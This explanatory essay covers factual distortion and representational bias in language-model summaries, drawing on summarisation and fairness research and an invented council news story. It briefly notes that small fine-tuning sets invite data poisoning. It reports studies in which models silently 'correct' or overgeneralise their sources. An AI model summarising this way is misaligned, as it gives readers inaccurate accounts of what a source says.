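# Factual distortion and representational bias in language-model summaries, and why they are harder to notice than overt failures

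## How language models summarise, and what a summary owes its source

Automatic summarisation turns one or more documents into a shorter text that keeps their most important information. Engineers have worked on it since the 1950s, at first with programs that counted words and ranked sentences, and later with neural networks that learned from examples. The field is now dominated by large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A good one can condense a news report, a meeting or a set of clinical notes into prose that readers rate as highly as a person's. But a well-written summary can still misstate its source or portray some groups of people less favourably than others, without any clumsy wording to alert the reader.

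Take an invented news item. It is the source, meaning the document (or documents) that a summary condenses:

> The council said on Tuesday that 40 of its 120 care workers would lose their posts in March. Dr Amira Khan, who led the review behind the decision, said night care would not be affected. Her deputy, Tom Reed, collected the figures.

A one-sentence summary of it, also invented, might run:

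> Forty council care workers will lose their posts in March, but night care will not be affected, said Dr Amira Khan, who led the review.

### Copying sentences and writing new ones

This summary is abstractive. It uses new wording, merges facts from two sentences and leaves Tom Reed out. An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. To make one, a program typically labels each sentence 1 for keep or 0 for drop, then joins the ones it keeps. If it keeps only the first sentence of the council story, the result is accurate but omits night care. If it keeps the first and third, the summary mentions "Her deputy, Tom Reed" without having introduced the woman he works for. According to *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024), copied sentences are fluent and faithful by nature but can be repetitive or disjointed, while new sentences are more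 concise and flexible but may contain information that is not in the source.

The risk of distortion tends to grow as a model rewords its source more heavily. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) made models reword their sources to increasing degrees and had people check the results. The summaries generally became less faithful to the source as their wording moved away from it, and the steepness of the drop depended partly on the model's training data. Chatbots normally write abstractive summaries, which reword the source.

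### How a model learns from pairs

Since GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, large language models have written usable summaries from an instruction alone. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. According to Zhang and colleagues, compact, locally run models remain attractive because large ones are costly to run and sending sensitive documents to an outside provider raises privacy concerns.

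The dataset for fine-tuning consists of pairs, each with a source and a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. For every position in the reference summary, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, given the source and the reference tokens so far. Training then lowers this quantity, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, D)$$

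Here $D$ is the source, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reference summary, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ is the set of numerical weights in the model. Suppose the model is given the council story and the words "Forty council care workers will lose their posts in". That position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives "March" a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability is 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, which makes "March" more likely the next time a similar passage comes up.

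If the writer of the reference summary had typed "May", the same formula would have made "May" more likely. The formula rewards agreement with the reference summary but does not measure agreement with the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a model can therefore produce text that conflicts with its input and still do reasonably well by this measure.

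The effect of a faulty training pair depends on the size of the training set. XSum, a standard collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, has 204,045 training pairs, so ten faulty ones make up 0.005% of it. If a council fine-tuned a model on 500 of its own reports, ten faulty pairs would make up 2% of the set, about four hundred times the share. A smaller set also means fewer adjustments to the model's weights. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models of one to eight billion parameters on 111,897 machine-written summaries, some of them marked as examples to avoid. They went through the set once, sixteen summaries at a time, which required about 7,000 adjustments, whereas 500 pairs would require 32.

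The share of training pairs that contain an error is only a rough guide to the error's effect, however. A single error will tend to have little effect when other pairs contradict it, but ten pairs that all make the same change to the same kind of story have little to counteract them. This makes small fine-tuning sets a natural target for data poisoning, which is the placing of altered examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

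Models keep habits from their fine-tuning data. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, ran four small models on 50 articles from each of two news collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. In XSum, 39% of the words in the reference summaries were absent from the article, compared with 17% in CNN/DailyMail. BART, whose training included the CNN/DailyMail summaries, took about 97% of its words from the source on both sets. The sample is small, but that is far more than the people who wrote XSum's summaries copied.

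### Faithfulness, factuality and entailment

Faithfulness is a summary's agreement with its source, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is its agreement with the world. A summary can have one without the other when the source is wrong. Suppose the reporter misheard and wrote that the council's care workers will go in March, when they will really go in May. A summary that gives the date as March is faithful but false, and correcting it to May would make it true but unfaithful.

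A detail in a summary can also be true without being faithful to the source, because the source does not contain it. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not state the year of the election, but the BBC's own one-line summary and the output of one of the models they tested both give it as 2016. In the same sentence, the model turned the candidate, Zac Goldsmith, into a "Zac Goldwin" who wanted to stand for Labour.

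Such additions are frequent in XSum because journalists wrote its reference summaries as introductions to their articles, not as summaries of them. In a sample of 500 reference summaries, three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word in 77%. Models trained on XSum also added outside material, but much less accurately than the journalists, and over 90% of it was wrong. Those were small models from 2020 or earlier, and current ones should get more of the background right.

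Faithfulness to the source is a more useful minimum standard for a summary than factual accuracy, even if readers want more than faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues took the view that a summariser may add background knowledge as long as the result is factual. This view has some merit, because some context improves a sports report and people who write summaries draw on what they know. But readers cannot tell from the summary alone that "2016" is true and "Goldwin" is false. They can check a faithful summary against its source, but they have no document to check for a detail that came from the model's training.

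Entailment makes the requirement more exact. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The council story entails "Some care workers will lose their posts", contradicts "The 40 workers will stay until May", and is neutral towards "The cuts will save money", which may or may not be true. The source should entail the summary, but the summary need not entail the source, since it leaves things out. The source should also entail the summary's claims about who said what. In the story Khan speaks only about night care, so "said Dr Amira Khan" is accurate if it applies to the second half of the summary and slightly off if a reader takes it to cover the job losses.

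A summary can contradict its source with little change to the wording. Huang and colleagues used a chat about a birthday in which Pam has no time to fetch balloons from a shop, and Robert offers to go if she texts him the address. In the summary from one of their models, Robert agreed to help "by providing the address of the store". The people, the errand and the address are all in the chat, but Pam was the one who would send the address. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned that model only on summaries in which GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, found no error.

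Such slips were common in the machine-written summaries collected for training. GPT-4o flagged unfaithful wording in 83% of the chat summaries by the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and in 30% of those by the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Both are small open models, and the summaries were judged by a model rather than by people.

### ROUGE, the usual score

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so researchers mostly score them with software. The most common score is ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of a summary overlaps with that of a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found that 79% of them used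 ROUGE.

Precision, $P$, is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. According to Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, the standard practice is now to report a combination of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the 25-word summary of the council story is the reference, changing "March" to "May" alters one word, so precision and recall are both 24/25 and ROUGE-1 is 0.96. Deleting "not" instead reverses the meaning of the second clause, but ROUGE-1 is higher, at about 0.98, because all 24 remaining words occur in the reference, which makes precision 1 and recall 24/25.

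By comparison, an accurate rewrite shares only 8 of its 21 words with the reference: "A third of council care jobs disappear in March, while night services stay as they are, according to Dr Amira Khan."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Faithful to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "March" changed to "May" | 0.96 | 0.92 | no |
| "not" deleted | 0.98 | 0.94 | no |
| Honest rewrite | 0.35 | 0.18 | yes |

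The example is artificial in that real systems do not reproduce a reference summary almost word for word, but the rewrite's low score is ordinary. *References Matter* reports a test that scored people's summaries of the same text against one another. The average ROUGE-L score was between 25 and 29 out of 100 in three collections. Two careful people who summarise the same article choose different words and often different facts, and both kinds of difference lower the ROUGE score.

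ROUGE is still useful, because a developer can compute it in seconds and a very low score can reveal that a model has missed the topic. But it is weak evidence of faithfulness. When Maynez and colleagues compared scores with human judgements of faithfulness, the correlation for the three versions of ROUGE lay between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while a score based on entailment reached 0.43. ROUGE also does not match readers' preferences very closely. Zhang and colleagues describe an early test of GPT-3 on news in which annotators overwhelmingly preferred its summaries to those of fine-tuned models, although the automatic scores ranked GPT-3's summaries lower.

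The software settings also add noise to the scores. Grusky scored one simple system under ten configurations. Reducing words to their stems, so that "worker" and "workers" match, raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points out of 100, and removing stopwords (very common words such as "the") lowered it by 2.21. The average gap between the five best models on the same dataset was 0.50 points. Many stopword lists include "not". With such a list, the council summary that has lost its "not" would be identical to the reference and score a perfect 1.

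### Two failures, overt and covert

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, expect a summariser to be faithful to its input and not to amplify the bias in it. A summary can fall short on either count, and the failure can be easy or hard to see:

- Factual distortion is a summary's departure from what its source supports, by altering, adding, overgeneralising or misleadingly omitting something.
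- Representational bias is a systematic difference in how summaries portray people that follows their group and not the content of the source.
- An overt failure is one that a reader can see from the output alone, such as a refusal, garbled text or abuse.
- A covert failure is one that shows only when someone compares the output with its source or with other outputs.

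## What counts as factual distortion

A summary contains a factual distortion when it makes a claim that its source does not support, or when its choice of supported claims leads readers to a conclusion that the source does not support. Checkers compare the summary only with its source, so an error repeated from the source does not count. Rewording that preserves the meaning does not count either, nor does leaving out Tom Reed.

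"Support" here mostly means entailment, with an allowance for reported speech. Strictly, the council story entails only that the council said 40 workers would lose their posts, not that they will. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, adopted a rule: a summary may state a clearly named speaker's claim as fact, but it must not present an anonymous claim as certain. The rule works well for a council announcing its own cuts, but less well for Khan's assurance about night care. She led the review and has a reason to defend it, so a careful summary attributes the claim to her.

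### The forms it takes

Each sentence in the middle column is an invented summary, or part of one, of the council story.

| Form | Summary | Council story |
|---|---|---|
| Changed name | "Dr Amira Reed led the review." | Dr Amira Khan led it. |
| Changed number | "The council will cut 120 care workers." | It will cut 40 of 120. |
| Changed date | "The workers will leave in May." | They will leave in March. |
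| Reversed relation | "Tom Reed led the review with his deputy, Dr Khan." | Reed is Khan's deputy. |
| Lost negation | "Night care will be affected, said Dr Khan." | She said it would not be. |
| Addition | "The workers' union has threatened to strike." | There is no mention of a union. |
| Overgeneralisation | "Council care workers will lose their posts in March." | A third of them will. |
| Misleading omission | "After leading a review of council care, Dr Khan said night care would not be affected." | The same review led to 40 job losses. |

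A summary can get one kind of detail right and another wrong. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give the example of a financial summary that correctly reports that Goldman Sachs made an acquisition but gives the price as $4.2 billion instead of the source's $2.8 billion. They scored names, relations and quantities separately on 800 articles and found an average correlation of only 0.15 between the scores, so correct names are weak evidence that the figures are correct.

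Summaries also need some latitude with numbers, because good ones often round or combine them. Katwe and colleagues accept a figure within 5% of the original, such as "approximately 2.5 million" for 2,487,000, and one that follows by arithmetic, such as a half-year total from two quarterly ones. So "a third of council care workers" is a fair rendering of 40 out of 120. But a flat 5% is too generous for small exact counts, since it would also allow "41 care workers" when the source gives 40. Including the word "approximately" matters more than the percentage, because readers then know the figure is rough.

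### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Researchers commonly divide these errors into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor rules out. They often call both "hallucinations". In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) deliberately produced both kinds to train small models to avoid them. They created intrinsic errors by replacing names and similar details in good summaries with false ones, and extrinsic errors by inserting information with no basis in the source.

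An intrinsic error is a summary sentence $s$ that contradicts the source $D$. In logical notation, $D \models \neg s$, which means that if the source is true, the sentence must be false. An extrinsic error is a sentence for which the source entails neither $s$ nor $\neg s$. "The workers will leave in May" is an intrinsic error, and the strike threat is an extrinsic one. Some errors fall between the two. For example, "Dr Khan and Tom Reed led the review" gives Reed a role he does not have in the story, but the story does not quite rule it out.

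An unsupported addition usually takes longer to confirm than a contradiction. A checker can expose the wrong month by finding the sentence with "March" in it, but has to read the whole source to show that the strike threat was invented. That is quick for a three-sentence news item and slow for a 200-page inquiry report. Additions also appear to be more frequent. In the summaries that Ding and colleagues annotated, about 12% of sentences contained an unsupported addition and about 3% a contradiction.

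Overgeneralisation and omission do not fit the division well. "Council care workers will lose their posts" does not flatly contradict the story, but it does not add outside material either, because it is a true claim with its limits removed. The misleading omission in the table contains no unsupported statement.

### When a model corrects its source

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to summarise a student's essay, which describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary instead describes him as an ancient Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which is true, so the teacher never learns of the student's mistake. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Harmful Factuality* to illustrate harmful factuality hallucination, their term for model output that is true of the world but unfaithful to its input. They class the example as intrinsic because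 the summary contradicts the essay.

To measure how often harmful factuality occurs, Li and colleagues replaced people, places and other named entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones. In one method, they added random noise to the numbers that BERT, an older language model, uses to represent a name, then picked the vocabulary entry closest to the result, so that "Einstein" might become "Bohr". In the other, they asked GPT-4o for a false name of the same type and similar length, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They then gave the altered texts to eight models with only an instruction to summarise them. They counted a case as harmful factuality if the summary contained the original name and not the planted one.

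Most of the altered names did not appear in the summaries in any form, because summaries are short. With the noise method, the models left out 68% to 85% of them. For each method, the table therefore gives the share of all altered names that the model restored and the share it restored among those it mentioned at all. The second figure follows from the published rates.

| Model | Noise: all names | Noise: mentioned names | GPT-4o's choice: all names | GPT-4o's choice: mentioned names |
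|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

When GPT-4o mentioned a name that the noise method had altered, it restored the correct name without saying so about one time in three. With the more natural replacements, it did so one time in ten. The noise method replaces even a name of several words with a single vocabulary entry, so some of its errors are probably odd enough to be easy to spot. Human writers' mistakes are more like the natural replacements, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

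Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviour gets worse as models grow, because larger models contain more knowledge that they can use to make corrections. GPT-4o restored about twice as many noise-altered names as GPT-4o-mini, and the largest Llama restored two and a half times as many as the smallest. But o4-mini, a compact model, had the highest rate, well above o1's. When GPT-4o generated the replacements, the three Llama models hardly differed. Scale seems to matter, but eight models from two companies are too few to separate its effect from that of differences in training.

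The position and importance of a name made a larger difference. With the noise method, GPT-4o restored 11.8% of altered names in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% in the last quarter. The figure was 20.5% for names central to the subject, which readers of a summary care most about. Part of the effect may come from the texts rather than the model's memory, since the main names in an article tend to recur. With the more natural replacements, GPT-4o's rate for the first quarter fell from 4.4% to 1.7% when Li and colleagues excluded names that occur more than once.

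When Li and colleagues added a short instruction telling the models to use only the knowledge in the given text and not their "interior knowledge", the rate roughly halved for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with the noise method. For GPT-4.1, it fell from over 5% to under 2.5%.

Silently correcting the essay's error does no harm to a reader who wants to know about Confucius, but it misleads the teacher, who wants to know what the essay says. Similarly, a lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs to see the witness's wrong date, because the mistake may affect how far to trust the witness. A model can serve both kinds of reader by reporting the claim and flagging the error, for instance: "The essay calls Confucius a US philosopher, although he was Chinese." Such open corrections were rare. Both names appeared together in fewer than 2% of cases for every model, and in some of those the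 model mistakenly treated the two names as different people.

### Inferences that the source leaves unstated

A newspaper report on the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he earned a sixth in 1986. A model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary is plainly faithful to readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but other readers cannot connect the jacket to the tournament. Ding and colleagues found that earlier collections of annotated summaries had no clear rule for such sentences, and that annotators labelled them inconsistently.

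They proposed a separate category. Let $E$ be established knowledge about the world. A sentence is "out-dependent" if the source alone does not entail it but the source and that knowledge together do:

$$D \not\models s \quad \text{and} \quad D \cup E \models s$$

They call it fabricated only if it also fails the second condition and does not contradict the source. They label a sentence "ambiguous" if it is faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. In one of their examples, a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests took place in 2007, but the source does not give that year for the move.

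Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several models, citing a web page whenever they relied on outside knowledge. They judged 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful, about 9% out-dependent and fewer than 1% ambiguous. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A strict checker who counted all of these as errors would put GPT-5's error rate at 22%, while a lenient one who counted only the unfaithful sentences would put it at 6%.

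The out-dependent category covers both explanations of the source's words and new facts. A reader who knows golf understands what "green jacket" means in the article. In another example, the source refers to the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary adds the year, 2014. Explaining the source's words seems a smaller liberty than adding a fact, and a reader who doubts the explanation knows which words to look up.

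Under the scheme, the extra knowledge must also make the sentence certain, not just likely. Many readers of the council story would infer that daytime care will get worse, since a third of the staff are leaving and Khan vouched only for the nights. But the council might hire agency staff, or the 40 posts might be office jobs. A summary that says daytime care will get worse presents a reasonable guess as fact, which is a distortion even if most readers would have guessed the same.

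Ding and colleagues assume that the source and the outside knowledge do not contradict each other. The student's essay breaks that assumption because it contradicts the truth about Confucius. In standard logic, contradictory statements entail every sentence, so the essay and the truth together would "support" any claim. When a source contains an error, the source's version has to take priority over outside knowledge, which can only fill gaps.

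### Claims that grow wider than the source

A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that two weekly doses were superior to placebo in improving blood-sugar control "through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. In a summary by Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the comparison with placebo and the time limit. The example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

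They looked for three ways in which a finding can become broader:

- A statement about a limited group becomes a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category without "some", "most" or a number, such as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens in general.
- A description becomes a recommendation, as when a finding that supports a diet becomes advice that doctors should consider it.

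Specialists coded each text for these features, and a colleague who did not know where the texts came from checked 100 of them, with good agreement. When given 100 medical abstracts and a plain request for a summary, Llama 3.3 introduced a broader claim in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. The recent models narrowed a broad claim in 2% to 5% of summaries. Random errors in scope should be split more evenly between the two directions.

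Human experts did much better on the full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries from three of the models with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that doctors write for other doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the digest. This is a demanding comparison, and university press offices might have done worse than the doctors.

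An instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the rate from 48% to 61% for ChatGPT-4o and from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 14% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, but they did not test this. Li and colleagues had more success with an instruction that named the specific thing to avoid, so asking a model to keep the original tense and the group studied might also work better. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

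Some of these changes are slight. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and the summary changed this to "does not significantly increase" them. Many people would call that a normal paraphrase. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that the public wants to know what a result means now, and they did not judge whether the evidence warranted the broader claims. They compared summaries with the original wording, which suits a test of faithfulness but counts harmless changes along with serious ones.

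A change of tense may mislead some readers more than others. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how widely scientific conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". On average, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones, and versions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.30 lower. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generic versions more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. A scientist may therefore read "statins reduce the risk" as one trial's result, while a patient takes it as a general truth.

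A result from the same study may help explain why models write this way. When Peters and colleagues asked for the best wording for a single significant finding, only 6% of people chose the bare generic, and 64% preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its answers.

### When leaving something out distorts

Every summary omits most of its source, so omission alone is not a fault. One way to judge omissions is to count the names, relations and figures that appear in a reference summary but not in the model's, as Katwe and colleagues do. This measures agreement with the choices of the person who wrote the reference. A summary loses marks for leaving out Tom Reed if that person happened to mention him, but the comparison misses any vital omission that the two summaries share.

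A better test is whether ordinary readers would draw a conclusion from the summary that they would drop or clearly narrow once they saw the missing passage. If so, the omission distorts. For example, the last row of the table of forms has the sentence "After leading a review of council care, Dr Khan said night care would not be affected." Readers would conclude that the service had come through its review more or less intact. They would abandon that view if they saw the sentence about 40 job losses, so omitting it distorts. The sentence about Reed would not change their conclusion, so it can be left out without distortion.

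Lack of space rarely justifies leaving out a fact. Mentioning the job losses takes no more space than mentioning night care, and a summariser with room for only one should include the one that readers would otherwise get wrong.

The dulaglutide summary fails this test too. Without the words "through 26 weeks", its readers would believe the drug works for as long as patients take it. The summary also omits the abstract's finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index. That omission passes the test because nothing in the summary would lead readers to expect weight loss.

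It is less clear whether a summary distorts if it reports the job losses but omits Khan's assurance, which might leave a family worried about an elderly relative's care at night. The answer depends on how many readers would conclude that night care is at risk, and people may disagree about that. A researcher could settle this by giving some readers the summary alone and others the summary with the missing sentence, then asking them all whether night care is at risk. If such omissions mainly affect people from one group, they are also evidence of representational bias.

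### A narrow definition or a wide one

Some researchers would prefer to count only contradictions and unsupported additions as factual distortion. With this narrow definition, a checker can test each sentence of the summary against the source and point to the result, and a developer can correct a wrong date without a theory of what readers believe. The definition also avoids treating a reasonable choice of emphasis as distortion.

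Even the narrow count requires judgement. One article in the collection used by Ding and colleagues reported that five holes-in-one in a day had equalled a record from 2002. According to a summary of the article, the golfer Camilo Villegas tied the record by scoring two. Ding and colleagues classed that as a plain fabrication, but of the four annotators who had labelled the sentence for an earlier study, one had called it benign and two questionable.

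The larger weakness of the narrow definition is that a summary passes if every sentence in it is true. The night-care summary would pass, and so would an extractive summary that copied only the reassuring parts of a safety report. Selective omission is therefore an obvious method for anyone who wants to mislead readers without getting caught.

A wide definition also covers misleading impressions. People act on what they take from a summary, so this definition is closer to the reason they care about distortion. But impressions differ between readers, as the ratings by scientists and laypeople show, so two studies with different judges may report very different rates for the same model. If a vague sense of unfairness were enough, almost any summary of a disputed subject would count as distorted.

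The wide definition is better as long as the checker can point to a specific source passage for each alleged distortion. For an overgeneralisation, that passage contains the limit that the summary dropped. For a misleading omission, it contains the fact that would change the reader's mind. If there is no such passage, the complaint is about emphasis or tone. This test still misses a summary that keeps every claim intact but makes them all sound gloomier, which can affect readers. It also requires a lot of reading, because the summary may contain no hint of the passage that matters.

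## What counts as representational bias

A checker can find a factual distortion by comparing one summary with its source. Representational bias rarely shows in a single summary, because it is a pattern across many of them. Take another invented summary of the council story:

> Night care will not be affected, said Amira Khan, who worked on the review with Tom Reed.

Nothing in the summary is plainly false, since Khan and Reed both worked on the review. But in the story she is Dr Khan, who led the review with Reed as her deputy, while readers of the summary will probably assume the two had equal rank. A model that blurs everyone's role in this way is a poor summariser but not a biased one. It is biased if it writes "who led the review" when the leader is a man, because women then lose credit that men in the same position keep.

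### Allocative and representational harm

The usual account of why this matters goes back to *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. The paper distinguishes allocative harm, in which a system unfairly denies people a resource or an opportunity, from representational harm, in which it demeans a group, stereotypes it or makes it invisible. Crawford gave examples of both in a keynote that year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. They included bank software that keeps refusing mortgages to women, which is allocative harm, and software that interprets smiling East Asian people as blinking, which is representational harm even if no one loses a resource.

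In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) say a system does representational harm if it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or does not acknowledge that they exist. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. About one in six named both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocative harm, such as unfair screening of CVs. Many of those papers used the allocative harm to justify the work but did not measure that harm.

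Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters in its own right. Language is one way people pass on beliefs about groups and keep some groups below others. On this view, summaries that repeatedly show men leading and women assisting do harm even if no woman loses a job because of them.

It may also keep someone from getting a job. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for a Black-sounding name brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, which an employer looking up an applicant might see. Summaries can affect a decision even more directly when an official reads them instead of the files. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this effect. Models summarised texts that balanced good and bad points and were identical except for the person's group. A script masked the words that revealed the group, and the models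 then made a decision from the masked summary. If the decisions still differ systematically by group, the models must have selected or worded the facts differently in the summaries.

Blodgett and colleagues also ask anyone who calls a system biased to explain what harm it does, how, and to whom. If the Khan summary is part of a pattern, Khan loses credit for her work and women in senior posts look rarer than they are. Readers who want to complain about the review also do not learn who was responsible for it.

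### Where it appears in a summary

The simplest disadvantage is being left out, which Steen and Markert call inclusion bias when a person's apparent group affects how likely the summary is to mention them. Two people who are similarly prominent in the source should be equally likely to appear in the summary. Omitting deputies called Tanya more often than deputies called Tom would be inclusion bias. Omitting Tom Reed is not a sign of it, because he has a minor part in the story.

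Steen and Markert class under-representation in summaries as an allocative harm, because people who follow the news through summaries will see less of the group. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), which follows Crawford's scheme, lists under-representation as a representational harm. Both descriptions fit, because a scientist left out of press summaries loses attention that might have brought her funding, and readers see fewer women in her field.

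A summary can also mention a person but omit the role that made them worth mentioning, as it does with Khan. Counting mentions doesn't detect this omission, because Khan and Reed each appear once.

Word choice matters most in abstractive summaries, where a model might reword "led the review" as "headed", "coordinated" or "helped with" it. Social scientists distinguish agentic words, which present someone as taking charge, from communal ones, which present them as warm and helpful. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two invented students. It described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader". The prompts for those two letters gave only a name, an age, a gender and a university, so the model had to make up almost everything else. A summariser has a source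 to follow, so it has less room to introduce such differences, but it still has some.

Wording can also mark one group as the exception. The gender-bias survey includes this in Crawford's scheme as "ex-nomination", or treating one group as so normal that it needs no label. For example, a reporter might write "politician" for a man and "female politician" for a woman. Steen and Markert found the same pattern in a version of BART trained on XSum. Its summaries described women appointed to a post as the "first woman" or "first female" to hold it, without support from the article, and almost never made the equivalent claim about men.

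Invented people raise a separate problem. If a model adds a union leader to the council story, the source can't settle whether that person is a man or a woman. Steen and Markert use "hallucination bias" to mean that invented people come from one group more often than another. Wan and colleagues use the same term to mean that the invented passages of a letter are as slanted as the whole letter, or more so. A model that invented equal numbers of men and women but made all the men directors and all the women assistants would pass Steen and Markert's test and could fail Wan and colleagues'.

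Steen and Markert also use the term "representation bias", which is easily confused with representational bias but is a much weaker notion. It covers any difference between summaries of sources that are alike except for the group the people in them belong to. English grammar makes some difference unavoidable, and Steen and Markert accept that a difference need not harm anyone. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, use "representation bias" differently, for training data that contains too few people from some group.

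Distinguishability, Steen and Markert's name for their score, is also a clearer name for what they describe. Summaries are distinguishable if someone can tell from them which group the source was about, even after neutral words have replaced the names and pronouns. This is a reason to look for representational bias but not proof of it, because the difference may be harmless, such as a tendency for summaries about men to mention the date first.

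### Equal representation

Researchers disagree about what an unbiased summary would look like. One answer is that every group should get equal space, whatever the source contains. An extractive summary of social media posts would then include the same number of posts from each group. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces this idea to theories of justice that seek to redress undeserved inequalities, such as those of birth.

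Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) argue in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* that a group's share of a summary matters because the selected posts get far more exposure than the thousands left out. The opinions of a group with few posts in the summary therefore reach few people. News sources are already lopsided. Steen and Markert counted gendered words such as "he" and "mother" in XSum articles and found that 74% were male, so a summariser that follows its sources will mostly write about men.

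Two collections used by Dash and colleagues show the problems with giving each group an equal share of a summary. One has 2,120 posts about the 2016 US presidential election, of which 62% favoured the Republican side, 31% the Democratic side and 7% neither. Equal shares would give the neutral posts a third of the summary. Although each post would be genuine, readers would think neutrality was between four and five times as common as it was. Another collection has 4,037 posts about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women. Only women mentioned serious side effects such as heart palpitations and shortness of breath. Equal shares would reduce women's posts to half of the summary, probably removing some of these warnings.

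An honest summary of a single document can't always represent groups equally. A report on a men's football match may not mention any women, so a summariser could include equal numbers of men and women only by inventing women or naming nobody.

A summary can also include equal numbers of women and men and still rely on crude stereotypes. The Khan summary, with one woman and one man, meets the equal-shares standard exactly. Steen and Markert wrote a deliberately sexist program that favoured sentences about men in sports stories and sentences about women in family stories. By the equal-shares standard, it appeared less biased than a program that chose sentences at random.

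Equal representation makes the most sense when readers want to know the range of views rather than how common each one is. An official reading responses to a public consultation might want the main arguments from tenants and landlords at equal length, even if landlords sent most of the responses. In that case, the summary should also state how many responses came from each group.

### Faithful reflection without amplification

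Steen and Markert hold that a summary should be faithful to its source without amplifying the source's bias. They decided against requiring equal representation because a model would have to counteract its source to achieve it. They do require it for people the model invents, because there is no source to follow.

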